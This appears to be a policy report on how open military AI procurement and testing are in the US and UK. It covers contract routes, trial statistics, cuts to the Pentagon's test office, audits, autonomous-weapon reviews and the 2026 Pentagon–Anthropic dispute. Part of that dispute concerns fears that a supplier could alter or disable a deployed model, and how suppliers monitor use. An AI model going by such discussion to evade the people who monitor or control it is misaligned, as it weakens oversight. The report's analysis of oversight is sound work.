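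The United States has made its purchasing rules more flexible. In 2015 the Pentagon set up what is now the Defense Innovation Unit to buy commercial technology. The unit uses a procedure called a commercial solutions opening, in which officials publish a problem they want to solve and companies propose existing products or ones they could adapt quickly. The resulting agreement is usually an "other transaction", which is exempt from most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts. This lets the two sides negotiate terms that a software company would accept. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often order production without another competition.

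In an ordinary purchase, the move from a prototype to thousands of weapons might give outsiders a new request for proposals with a fuller specification. Under an other transaction, the only public description could be the short problem statement written before the prototype existed.

The Pentagon used this route for Replicator, an initiative it announced in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It said that Replicator would follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and ethical AI, which call for rigorous testing and approval by senior officials. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how officials would fit these steps into such a short schedule. The pressure to move quickly has since increased. In January 2026, the head of the Pentagon ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

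Britain's 2024 procurement model keeps more of the ordinary process but spreads decisions over time, because programmes field a minimum version first and improve it later. Suppose the first version of the loitering munition asks an operator to approve every attack, and an update a year later lets it attack without approval if it loses contact. The original RFP would still be public but would no longer match the weapon in service. The model adds expert checks at the start of a programme, but these would miss such a change unless someone repeated them for the update.

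Faster procurement need not be less open. A ministry could publish a one-page notice for each major update faster than it could run a new tender. But detailed requirements are likely to be the first records to disappear in a faster process, because they take time to write, and an award notice with a name and a price is a poor substitute for them.

### AI inside a larger purchase

Even a slow and open tender can fail to reveal AI. Goussac and Boulanin point out that forces usually buy AI as a component rather than as a separate product, and that one weapon may contain several AI functions, such as recognising objects, combining sensor data, navigating and predicting when parts will fail.

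Suppose a ministry buys armoured vehicles for €400 million, including target-recognition software worth €4 million. The award notice lists the vehicle manufacturer and the total price. An analyst who counted the whole contract as AI spending would overstate that spending a hundredfold, and one who searched contract titles for AI terms would miss the software. Neither would learn which company wrote it unless the manufacturer or a subcontract record identified the company.

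In late 2022 a Chinese signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth about $354,000 that included four workstations from Nvidia, the American chip company. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* found the workstations in procurement records, which do not show whether export-controlled hardware ever reached the military. A search of contract titles would probably have missed this purchase. McFaul and colleagues' later study used "construction" as one of the terms that marked a title as unrelated to AI.

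Upgrades are harder to find in procurement records than new equipment. An army might pay for better recognition software under an existing maintenance contract, with no new tender and a description such as "software support". If it buys AI as a service, spending databases would show the same regular payments even if the supplier replaced the software with a version that picks its own targets.

Britain's planned "digital targeting web" could be especially hard to follow through contract awards. The government wants it by 2027 and expects AI to help cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. It would connect many sensors, programs and weapons, so the ministry could buy it through dozens of contracts for networks, data storage and radios. Even taken together, the award notices might not show which program recommended targets.

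Searching by programme would work better than searching for AI terms. An outsider could start with a weapon or network known to use AI, list its main contractors, and follow their budget lines, contract changes and job advertisements. This takes more work and depends on someone having already revealed the AI. A ministry could make the search much easier by marking any contract that includes AI for selecting or recommending targets, without describing how the software works.

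### Whether buyers keep their promises on responsible AI

Many governments have promised to use military AI responsibly. The Pentagon's principles, for example, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Purchasing can provide evidence of whether governments keep this promise, since a ministry that wants traceable software has to ask a supplier to build it.

Goussac and Boulanin looked for that evidence and concluded that how states implement their commitments when they buy AI "remains difficult to establish". They had better access than most outsiders, because they interviewed officials and other experts and held a closed workshop as well as reading policy documents and public statements. They do not present their three cases as typical, but the connection between policies and purchases was unclear even in the United States and the United Kingdom, which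 publish more about their AI policies than most countries.

In Britain, a November 2024 directive requires responsible practices in every defence project that includes AI, and each major part of the defence ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee them. Yet the procurement model does not explain how officials should apply these commitments when they choose or manage a supplier. Ukraine's digital ministry was more direct about its priorities, stating in a 2024 white paper that it did not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence because the country needed to innovate quickly.

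The principles are too general to look for in a tender. For the loitering munition, "governable" could mean that an operator must be able to call off an attack until two seconds before impact. If the RFP contained that requirement, an outsider could see that someone had turned the principle into something a supplier could build and a tester could check. If it didn't, the requirement might be in a classified annex or in the contract, or the ministry might never have asked for it.

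## Test reports, audits and reports to legislatures

If the army wants operators to be able to call off the loitering munition until two seconds before impact, somebody has to launch one, send the order and see whether it turns away to check that this works. The testers usually work for the manufacturer or the ministry. Legislators mostly receive summaries of the results, though auditors sometimes read the full results on their behalf. The United States has elaborate arrangements for testing, auditing and reporting, several of which changed in 2025 and 2026, while Britain relies more on what its defence ministry reports about itself.

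### Who tests military AI

The manufacturer tests a weapon first, while still developing it. The programme office, which is buying the weapon, then runs or supervises developmental tests to check whether it meets the specification. In later operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. In the United States, each armed service has its own operational testers. A separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees their work on the larger or more important programmes.

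Most of the people involved in testing a weapon have a stake in the result. The manufacturer wants a sale, the programme office wants its programme to survive, and the army's operational testers belong to the service that asked for the weapon. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to provide independent assessments after embarrassing failures such as the Sergeant York air defence gun, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. DOT&E is independent of the services, but its director works under the defense secretary, who can shrink the office.

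Independence also depends on who designs the trials and who holds the data. Army testers are less independent than they appear on an organisation chart if they use decoys the manufacturer chose and score hits with software the manufacturer wrote. This problem may grow. DOT&E said in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it wanted to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all of them.

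Combining the tests makes technical sense. DOT&E has argued that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, also wants testers involved from the start and tests repeated as a product develops. Faults found early are cheaper to fix. But a failure rate that combines company and army trials is harder for outsiders to interpret, unless the testers report who chose the scenarios and who scored the results.

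Goussac and Boulanin advise checking suppliers' claims independently. A small ministry might find this expensive, because testing convincingly for a rare failure takes many trials.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the manufacturer claims that the munition attacks the wrong kind of vehicle in no more than one launch in 1,000. Testers run *n* independent trials and see no such failure. A munition with failure rate *p* would pass all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers find the *p* that makes this probability 5%, because a clean record would be even less likely at any higher failure rate.

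If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
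|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,740. Even a munition that really does fail only once in 1,000 launches has just a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For an even chance, its failure rate would have to be about one in 4,300. A ministry that quotes "one in 1,000" after 60 trials must be relying on something else, such as a simulation or the manufacturer's word.

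The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers take 100 images on each of 30 flights, they have 3,000 images, but all the images from one flight share the same weather, light and vehicles. If the recogniser tends to go wrong for a whole flight at a time, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the upper bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%.

A material change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier trials because they tested the old version. Suppose the supplier retrains the image recogniser and the new version completes 100 trials without a failure. Those trials alone show only that it probably fails less than 3% of the time. The earlier results would still be useful if engineers could show that the update affected only the battery monitor, but a retrained recogniser may treat any image differently. Testers can run stored images through the new version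 quickly and cheaply, but developers may already have used those images to find and correct mistakes. In that case, an error-free result is weak evidence of how the software will handle new images.

Where a system is tested matters as much as which version is tested. If testers run 2,900 trials in the desert and 100 in a city, all without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for that mix of trials but 3% for the city alone. An army that planned to fight mostly in cities could not rely on the lower figure.

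Testers cannot fly enough live trials to cover every version in every place. DOT&E accepts that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and wants more use of simulation, provided that testers keep comparing its predictions with physical results. Testers can run thousands of simulated trials, but if buses are easier to recognise in the simulator than in reality, running more trials will make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. A legislator who hears that the munition passed 3,000 trials would want to know how many were live trials of the current software.

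### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

DOT&E's annual report to Congress is probably the best regular public source on how American weapons perform in tests. The report for 2024 ran to 498 pages, according to CBS News. The latest, published in March 2026, covers the 2025 fiscal year and includes entries on many programmes, among them the F-35 fighter, the Navy's MQ-25 uncrewed aircraft and the Army's air-launched drones. DOT&E arranges the report by programme, so a reader interested in AI has to know which programmes include it. The entries are summaries and lack the underlying data needed to recalculate a failure rate.

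On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work not required by law and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
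| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press accounts describe a larger cut. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office started with 126 posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it lost nearly 100. The counts may include different posts, but GAO and Military Times agree that 30 remained. The office has since regained some of the lost posts, though very few in land warfare, which would presumably cover an army's loitering munition.

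DOT&E also reduced its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. On these figures, it had about three programmes per civilian post before the staff cuts and just under four in January 2026, so the shorter list offset much of the loss of staff. That average is misleading if the remaining staff lack expertise in the weapons they assess. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These officers are not neutral about cuts to their own office, but the staffing figures make their account believable.

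The cuts also disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months, because the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract and the contractor managed the data repository. GAO suggested considering a repository of the Pentagon's own.

Fast-track purchases may matter more for AI. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for prototyping and fielding equipment quickly. Military Times reports that in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on this route. DOT&E's officers worried that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. Not all of these programmes involve AI, but the route suits software that a service wants within months. Legislators would usually not find such software in DOT&E's annual report.

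In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised greater efficiency, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Robert Behler, who ran DOT&E during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do the work, "especially the annual report", but the office still published the report. In June 2026 DOT&E was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress, while the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

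### What the auditors found

GAO is more independent than DOT&E because it works for Congress and the defense secretary cannot cut its staff. Its AI audits have mostly examined how the Pentagon manages and buys the technology, rather than how often a recognition system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined the Pentagon's inventory of its AI projects and found that the first version left out classified work. Officials said that later phases would address this. GAO recommended a plan for completing the inventory and has since marked the recommendation as implemented, because the Pentagon produced a high-level roadmap. Producing a roadmap does not establish that the inventory is now complete or that it includes classified systems. Six of the audit's seven recommendations are closed. The one still open is for the Pentagon to define who is responsible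 for what when its organisations work together on AI. In August 2026, officials expected to finish that in April 2027.

The second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), examined the Pentagon's guidance on buying AI. The auditors asked 13 private companies how they buy AI, then looked for similar advice in the Pentagon. They found no department-wide guidance and no timetable for writing any, although several offices had produced informal material. GAO still lists all four of its recommendations as open, though it has not updated any of them since May 2025. By then the Pentagon was reviewing a draft internally, and the Army, Navy and Air Force were waiting for the department to act before writing their own versions.

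After a later review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the other three systematically collect lessons from such purchases. Otherwise, if one programme office found that a supplier's system was less accurate in rain than the supplier had claimed, the next office to buy from that supplier might never find out.

Legislators can learn from these audits whether the Pentagon has the procedures it says it needs. They can also follow each recommendation for years on a public page that includes the department's reply, which is more than most ministries offer. But to learn how a particular weapon performs, they would still need a DOT&E report or a classified briefing.

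### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (current version January 2023), requires a senior review of certain weapons in addition to the legal review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), such a weapon needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

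The directive also requires testing to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stops or asks its operator for instructions if it cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended. Testers must examine the weapon again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The directive sets no maximum failure rate or number of trials, so two weapons could satisfy it with very different amounts of evidence. It applies only to weapons, which probably excludes much targeting software, including Maven if the military uses it only to recommend targets.

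The Pentagon has disclosed very little about how it uses the review. An earlier official statement said that no weapon had needed to go through it, which Breaking Defense noted could mean either that none had qualified or that every candidate had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that journalists asked repeatedly after the 2023 revision and learned little. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming".

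The directive may be about to change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the Pentagon must then review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a rushed update would compress testing and lead to deaths among civilians and American troops. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, a risk the existing one hardly addresses. As of early December 2026, no new version appears to be public. The law requires the secretary to report and explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, so their members may know more than the public.

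### The reports Congress requires

*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2024 as section 1066 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, requires the defence secretary to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those still under review and those that did not pass.

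A year later Congress went further with *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration. The same section added legal reviews to three of the four lists. The committees should now find out from the annual report if Pentagon lawyers rejected an autonomous weapon or officials let one skip its legal review. Article 36 has no comparable requirement to report to legislatures.

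The first report was due on 31 December 2025 and the second is due at the end of 2026. No copy of the first appears to be public. Congress wanted the reports in unclassified form, which DefenseScoop (2024) considered notable for public transparency. However, the act only requires the Pentagon to send them to the committees, not to publish them, and it allows a classified annex. The Pentagon could put every weapon's name in the annex and leave little more than headings in the unclassified part.

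Even if the lists were public, they would give only names and dates, not failure rates, software versions or conditions of use. They also cover only lethal autonomous weapons, so a munition whose operator approves each target would not normally appear, even if the operator has three seconds to decide and nearly always agrees.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the senior review into law, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its text largely follows Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would make DOT&E publish its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how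 well people and machines work together.

Published standards would help outsiders most, because they would show what the minister means by "passed" without revealing how any one weapon performed. The repository could be more useful to the committees, since even 3,000 trials without a failure may not show what happens in a war. However, the Arms Control Association describes the draft's path through Congress as uncertain, and the House version contains less on the subject. On 22 October 2026 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add guardrails on military AI to the bill. DOT&E would have to use whatever staff it has by then to check that the weapons work against a realistic enemy.

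### Britain's policy on dependable AI

Britain issued its directive on responsible AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2024. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee it in 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. They check that their organisation has suitable procedures and submit an annual statement backed by "auditable evidence", but they do not test or certify AI systems themselves. Project teams manage most risks locally, but senior officials or ministers may have to approve uses that are new, contentious or especially risky.

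The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the officers' first statements in 11 pages. The ministry is frank about some weaknesses. All the officers reported needing more suitably qualified people, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. It describes responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". Just over half of the organisations, and possibly more, have introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and a minority do not use AI yet. Contract terms are inconsistent, suppliers vary in ability, and some parts of the ministry lack the expertise to be "intelligent customers". A legislator could use these admissions to ask who is checking suppliers' claims in the meantime.

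The document names no AI system, gives no test results and describes no incidents. It also doesn't give the number of systems in use or of decisions that went to ministers. It mostly reports findings for "most" or "several" organisations, so a reader cannot tell whether the Army or the Hydrographic Office has the gaps. The ministry concludes by promising to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list any.

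Some of its reassurances are impossible to assess. The ministry writes that the management of AI ethics varies between organisations "but is appropriate to ethical risks held". That may be right, but the ministry is relying on its own view of how its officers assessed their own organisations. The evidence can be audited, which is a good start, but the document reports no outside audit. An ethics panel that includes academics and critics had met ten times by then and reviewed some real cases, but its role is advisory.

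The ministry says that it published the findings as part of its commitment to transparency. They make the institution easier to understand, but they cannot replace an account of what it has fielded. The American lists would identify weapons without explaining whether anyone was competent to test them. A British member of parliament asking about the loitering munition would learn from *Laying the Groundwork* that the ministry is short of experts, but not whether any of its experts had examined the munition.

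### Whether classified oversight counts as transparency

Much of the information about testing that Congress can obtain is classified, and the same is probably true of other legislatures that get any. Some people would say that this information is still secret even if a committee sees it. Others think that sharing it with a committee is the only openness a defence ministry can responsibly offer about a weapon it may soon use.

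The case for counting closed reports to legislatures as transparency is that legislators can act on information in ways the public cannot. A committee that learns in closed session that a munition fails too often in cities can refuse the money, demand new trials or send in auditors. It can see the munition's detection rate and the conditions in which its sensor makes errors, which would have to stay out of any public version. Legislators also do not work for the minister, so telling them is disclosure in the ordinary sense.

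GAO's 2022 audit shows how secret and public oversight can work together. GAO sent the full version to its official recipients in February and released a public version in March that left out the details the Pentagon considered sensitive. Readers still learned that the inventory omitted classified projects, and they could see what GAO recommended and whether the Pentagon agreed.

The first objection is that the Pentagon itself decided what to remove from that audit, and it decides what goes into a classified annex. Members who read the annex cannot explain to voters why they supported or opposed a weapon, and voters cannot judge whether the members asked sensible questions. Committee members also cannot show a classified trial report to outside experts, such as a university statistician who could tell them whether 60 trials are enough. Foreign governments and humanitarian organisations normally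 get none of the classified material.

Classified oversight is also easy to weaken without outsiders noticing. GAO found that DOT&E had lost some of the secure workspace its staff need for classified programmes, and the public knows this only because GAO included it in an unclassified report. A minister can also tell critics that the oversight committee has seen everything, even if its members may have had only an hour to read a summary.

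On balance, classified oversight counts as transparency, but only towards the people who receive the information, and it is much more useful if they can check it. A committee that can call on independent testers and cleared auditors has some means of checking what it is told, but one that only hears a briefing is in much the same position as the member of parliament who was told that the munition had passed. Neither arrangement gives the public a reason for confidence unless some evidence of it is also public.

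The Pentagon could leave that trace without naming any weapon, by publishing the number of entries in each of the four lists it must send Congress and keeping the names in the annex. If the lists are short, it could publish totals for several years combined. If the list of weapons that failed review stayed empty until 2029 while the list of waivers grew, voters could reasonably ask whether the review had ever stopped a weapon.

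## Contract terms between defence ministries and AI suppliers

When a defence ministry buys AI from a company, its rights to test the system, see what data the developers used and be told about updates normally come from the contract. An auditor can read test results only if somebody had the right to run the test. A ministry that leaves these rights out of the contract to save time may have to pay for them later or do without.

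Outsiders rarely see contract terms, since an award notice typically gives only the supplier and perhaps the price. In 2026, however, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over two limits on how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Court filings and company statements then disclosed some terms that would normally have stayed private.

### Clauses that create information

Goussac and Boulanin regard the contract as a critical stage because it settles what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for failures. The contract can also help the lawyers who review weapons by requiring the supplier to share documents and providing for new assessments as the software changes. The table shows what seven kinds of clause could reveal, and to whom.

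| Clause | What the ministry could learn | Who else could learn something |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Whether the product meets an agreed error rate | Legal reviewers and auditors; the public, if the ministry publishes the rate |
| Data and model documentation | What the developers trained the software on, and where they know it fails | Legal reviewers |
| Access for government testers | How the software performs in the ministry's own tests | Auditors and legislators, through test reports |
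| Notice of updates | What the supplier is changing, and when | Legal reviewers, who can decide whether to look again |
| Incident reporting | Faults that the supplier or its other customers have found | The supplier, if the ministry must report failures in the field |
| Limits on use | Which uses the supplier considers unsafe or unacceptable | The supplier, but only if it can see how forces use the product |
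| Confidentiality | Nothing new | Depends on whom the clause allows to see the rest |

A performance threshold means little without the test used to check it. Suppose the contract for the loitering munition allows its recogniser to flag at most 1% of civilian vehicles as military. Before accepting delivery, the ministry tests the recogniser on 300 civilian vehicles and allows up to three false alarms. A recogniser with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test by chance about 35% of the time, while one with a rate of 2% would pass about 15% of the time. The supplier will want a lenient test and the ministry will want a strict one, so an outsider would need to see both the threshold and the test to know what performance the ministry had agreed to accept.

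Documentation of the training data lets the lawyers reviewing a weapon compare that data with the place where the army expects to fight. If all the images show summer roads, the lawyers have a reason to ask how the system performs in snow. But a munition maker may have built its image-recognition system on another company's model and know little about that model's data, so the documentation clause has to cover subcontractors too. Access for testers is most useful if they can try images the supplier has never seen and the contract lets the ministry keep and share the results.

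The ministry needs notice of an update early enough to test it before it arrives, especially when it buys AI as a service. Incident reports can go in both directions. A supplier could warn the ministry about a fault that another customer found, and the ministry could tell the supplier that the munition had dived on a bus. Ministries may be reluctant to report such a mistake to a company, but without a report, the people best able to find the fault might never hear of it. Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

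A confidentiality clause can prevent the procurement office from sharing data with legal reviewers and auditors. The simplest remedy is to name the reviewers, the state auditor and the relevant parliamentary committee as permitted recipients before the parties sign the contract.

### SIPRI's case for publishing what suppliers must provide

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish their expectations of AI suppliers instead of working them out in each negotiation. They want the published expectations to turn principles such as reliability and traceability into acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and testing protocols.

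The main argument for defence ministries publishing their requirements for military AI is that suppliers make many of the important design decisions early. A company that knows the requirements can build them in from the start, which is cheaper than changing a finished product. Clear requirements should also shorten procurement, since officials and suppliers would spend less time asking each other for documents. In writing down its requirements, a ministry could check whether they matched its legal obligations and its promises about responsible AI. Outsiders could compare a tender with the published standard without learning how any particular weapon performs.

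Goussac and Boulanin admit that putting principles into procurement is hard. Officials need enough technical knowledge to question suppliers' claims. Software whose workings nobody can fully explain is difficult to test, and fixed requirements fit poorly with products that keep changing. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their algorithms secret. Goussac and Boulanin leave these problems to further work. There is also no single error rate that suits every use, as the recogniser's very different results on the busy road and near the front showed. A ministry might do better to publish how it sets the rate for each use.

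No ministry appears to have published everything it asks of AI suppliers, though several have published related material. Japan's defence ministry issued a guideline in June 2025 on responsible AI in the research and development of defence systems. Britain's JSP 936 directive is public, but it mainly sets out what the ministry's own organisations must do. In November 2025 Britain also began piloting the AI Model Arena, which assesses AI models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A supplier whose model is assessed there should learn something about what the ministry wants.

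The Pentagon planned to go further in its 2022 strategy for responsible AI, which called for guidance to industry and standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what to do if the Pentagon could not use a product in line with its ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin cite all these documents but do not report that any contains the error rates and test protocols they recommend. When SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented the recommendations to diplomats in Geneva in March 2026, the discussion was still about the need for guidance.

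### The January 2026 memorandum

In 2026 the Pentagon published one clear expectation of suppliers, which concerned how it could use their AI rather than how well the AI had to perform. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they had 180 days to do it, which would have ended on 8 July.

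The clauses planned in 2022 would have given the Pentagon more information about the software it was buying. The 2026 clause provides no new information and may reduce what the Pentagon learns, because a supplier that cannot restrict lawful uses has less reason to explain in the contract which of them its product handles badly.

Anthropic was already negotiating over this point. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal trial court ruling, describes the dispute in detail, and neither side contests most of its account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for its commercial customers and allowed offensive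 cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and the company stated in its complaint that it had never tested the model for that purpose. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with data about Americans. It was therefore asking for a limit stricter than the law, which the Pentagon was unwilling to accept from a supplier.

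Pentagon officials did not claim to want either use, but they disputed who should set the limit. The radio station WFMD quoted a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

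### The designations and the two court cases

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

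Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

In the Northern District of California, Anthropic challenged the designation made under a law on the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. The court ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under the statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that Michael had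 emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say "I think we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On free speech, the court concluded that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of contract terms, not from anything it had said, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

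The courts applied different statutes and also saw the same events differently. The Washington majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The California court had found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Both could be right, because a company that cannot alter a deployed model still trains the next one. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and the California court found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would not be enough, so its ruling seems better supported on the narrow question of sabotage.

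On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the court would probably agree, and the court appears not to have decided by early December. Claude therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 act, even though the California court ruled against the other designation and the wider ban. After preliminary rulings in March and April split the same way, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

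### The terms that became public

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. It added new language on surveillance on 2 March. The table compares OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's, as the California court described them.

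| Subject | Anthropic's terms in January 2026 | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Fewer restrictions than for commercial customers | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Claude's rival may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws |
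| What the supplier can see | Not the users' prompts, nor the risk scores that a monitoring program gives them | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own monitoring software and has cleared staff involved |
| Control after deployment | None | OpenAI can update its safeguards |

Company statements revealed Anthropic's two prohibitions and OpenAI's clauses, and the litigation revealed much of how Anthropic's arrangement worked in practice. It showed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and no direct view of what the military did with Claude. It also showed that the Pentagon tests new models by giving them prompts that imitate real tasks, then comparing their answers with those of earlier models or of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The court's account of them gives no scores, so a legislator could not learn from it how well Claude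 did.

Unlike a press release, the court case also allowed some checking. Michael had written that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which sounds like a company asking to authorise strikes. He later explained in a sworn declaration that he meant a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Such a call could still be a serious inconvenience during an operation, but this is a much narrower claim, and the public might not have heard it without the lawsuit.

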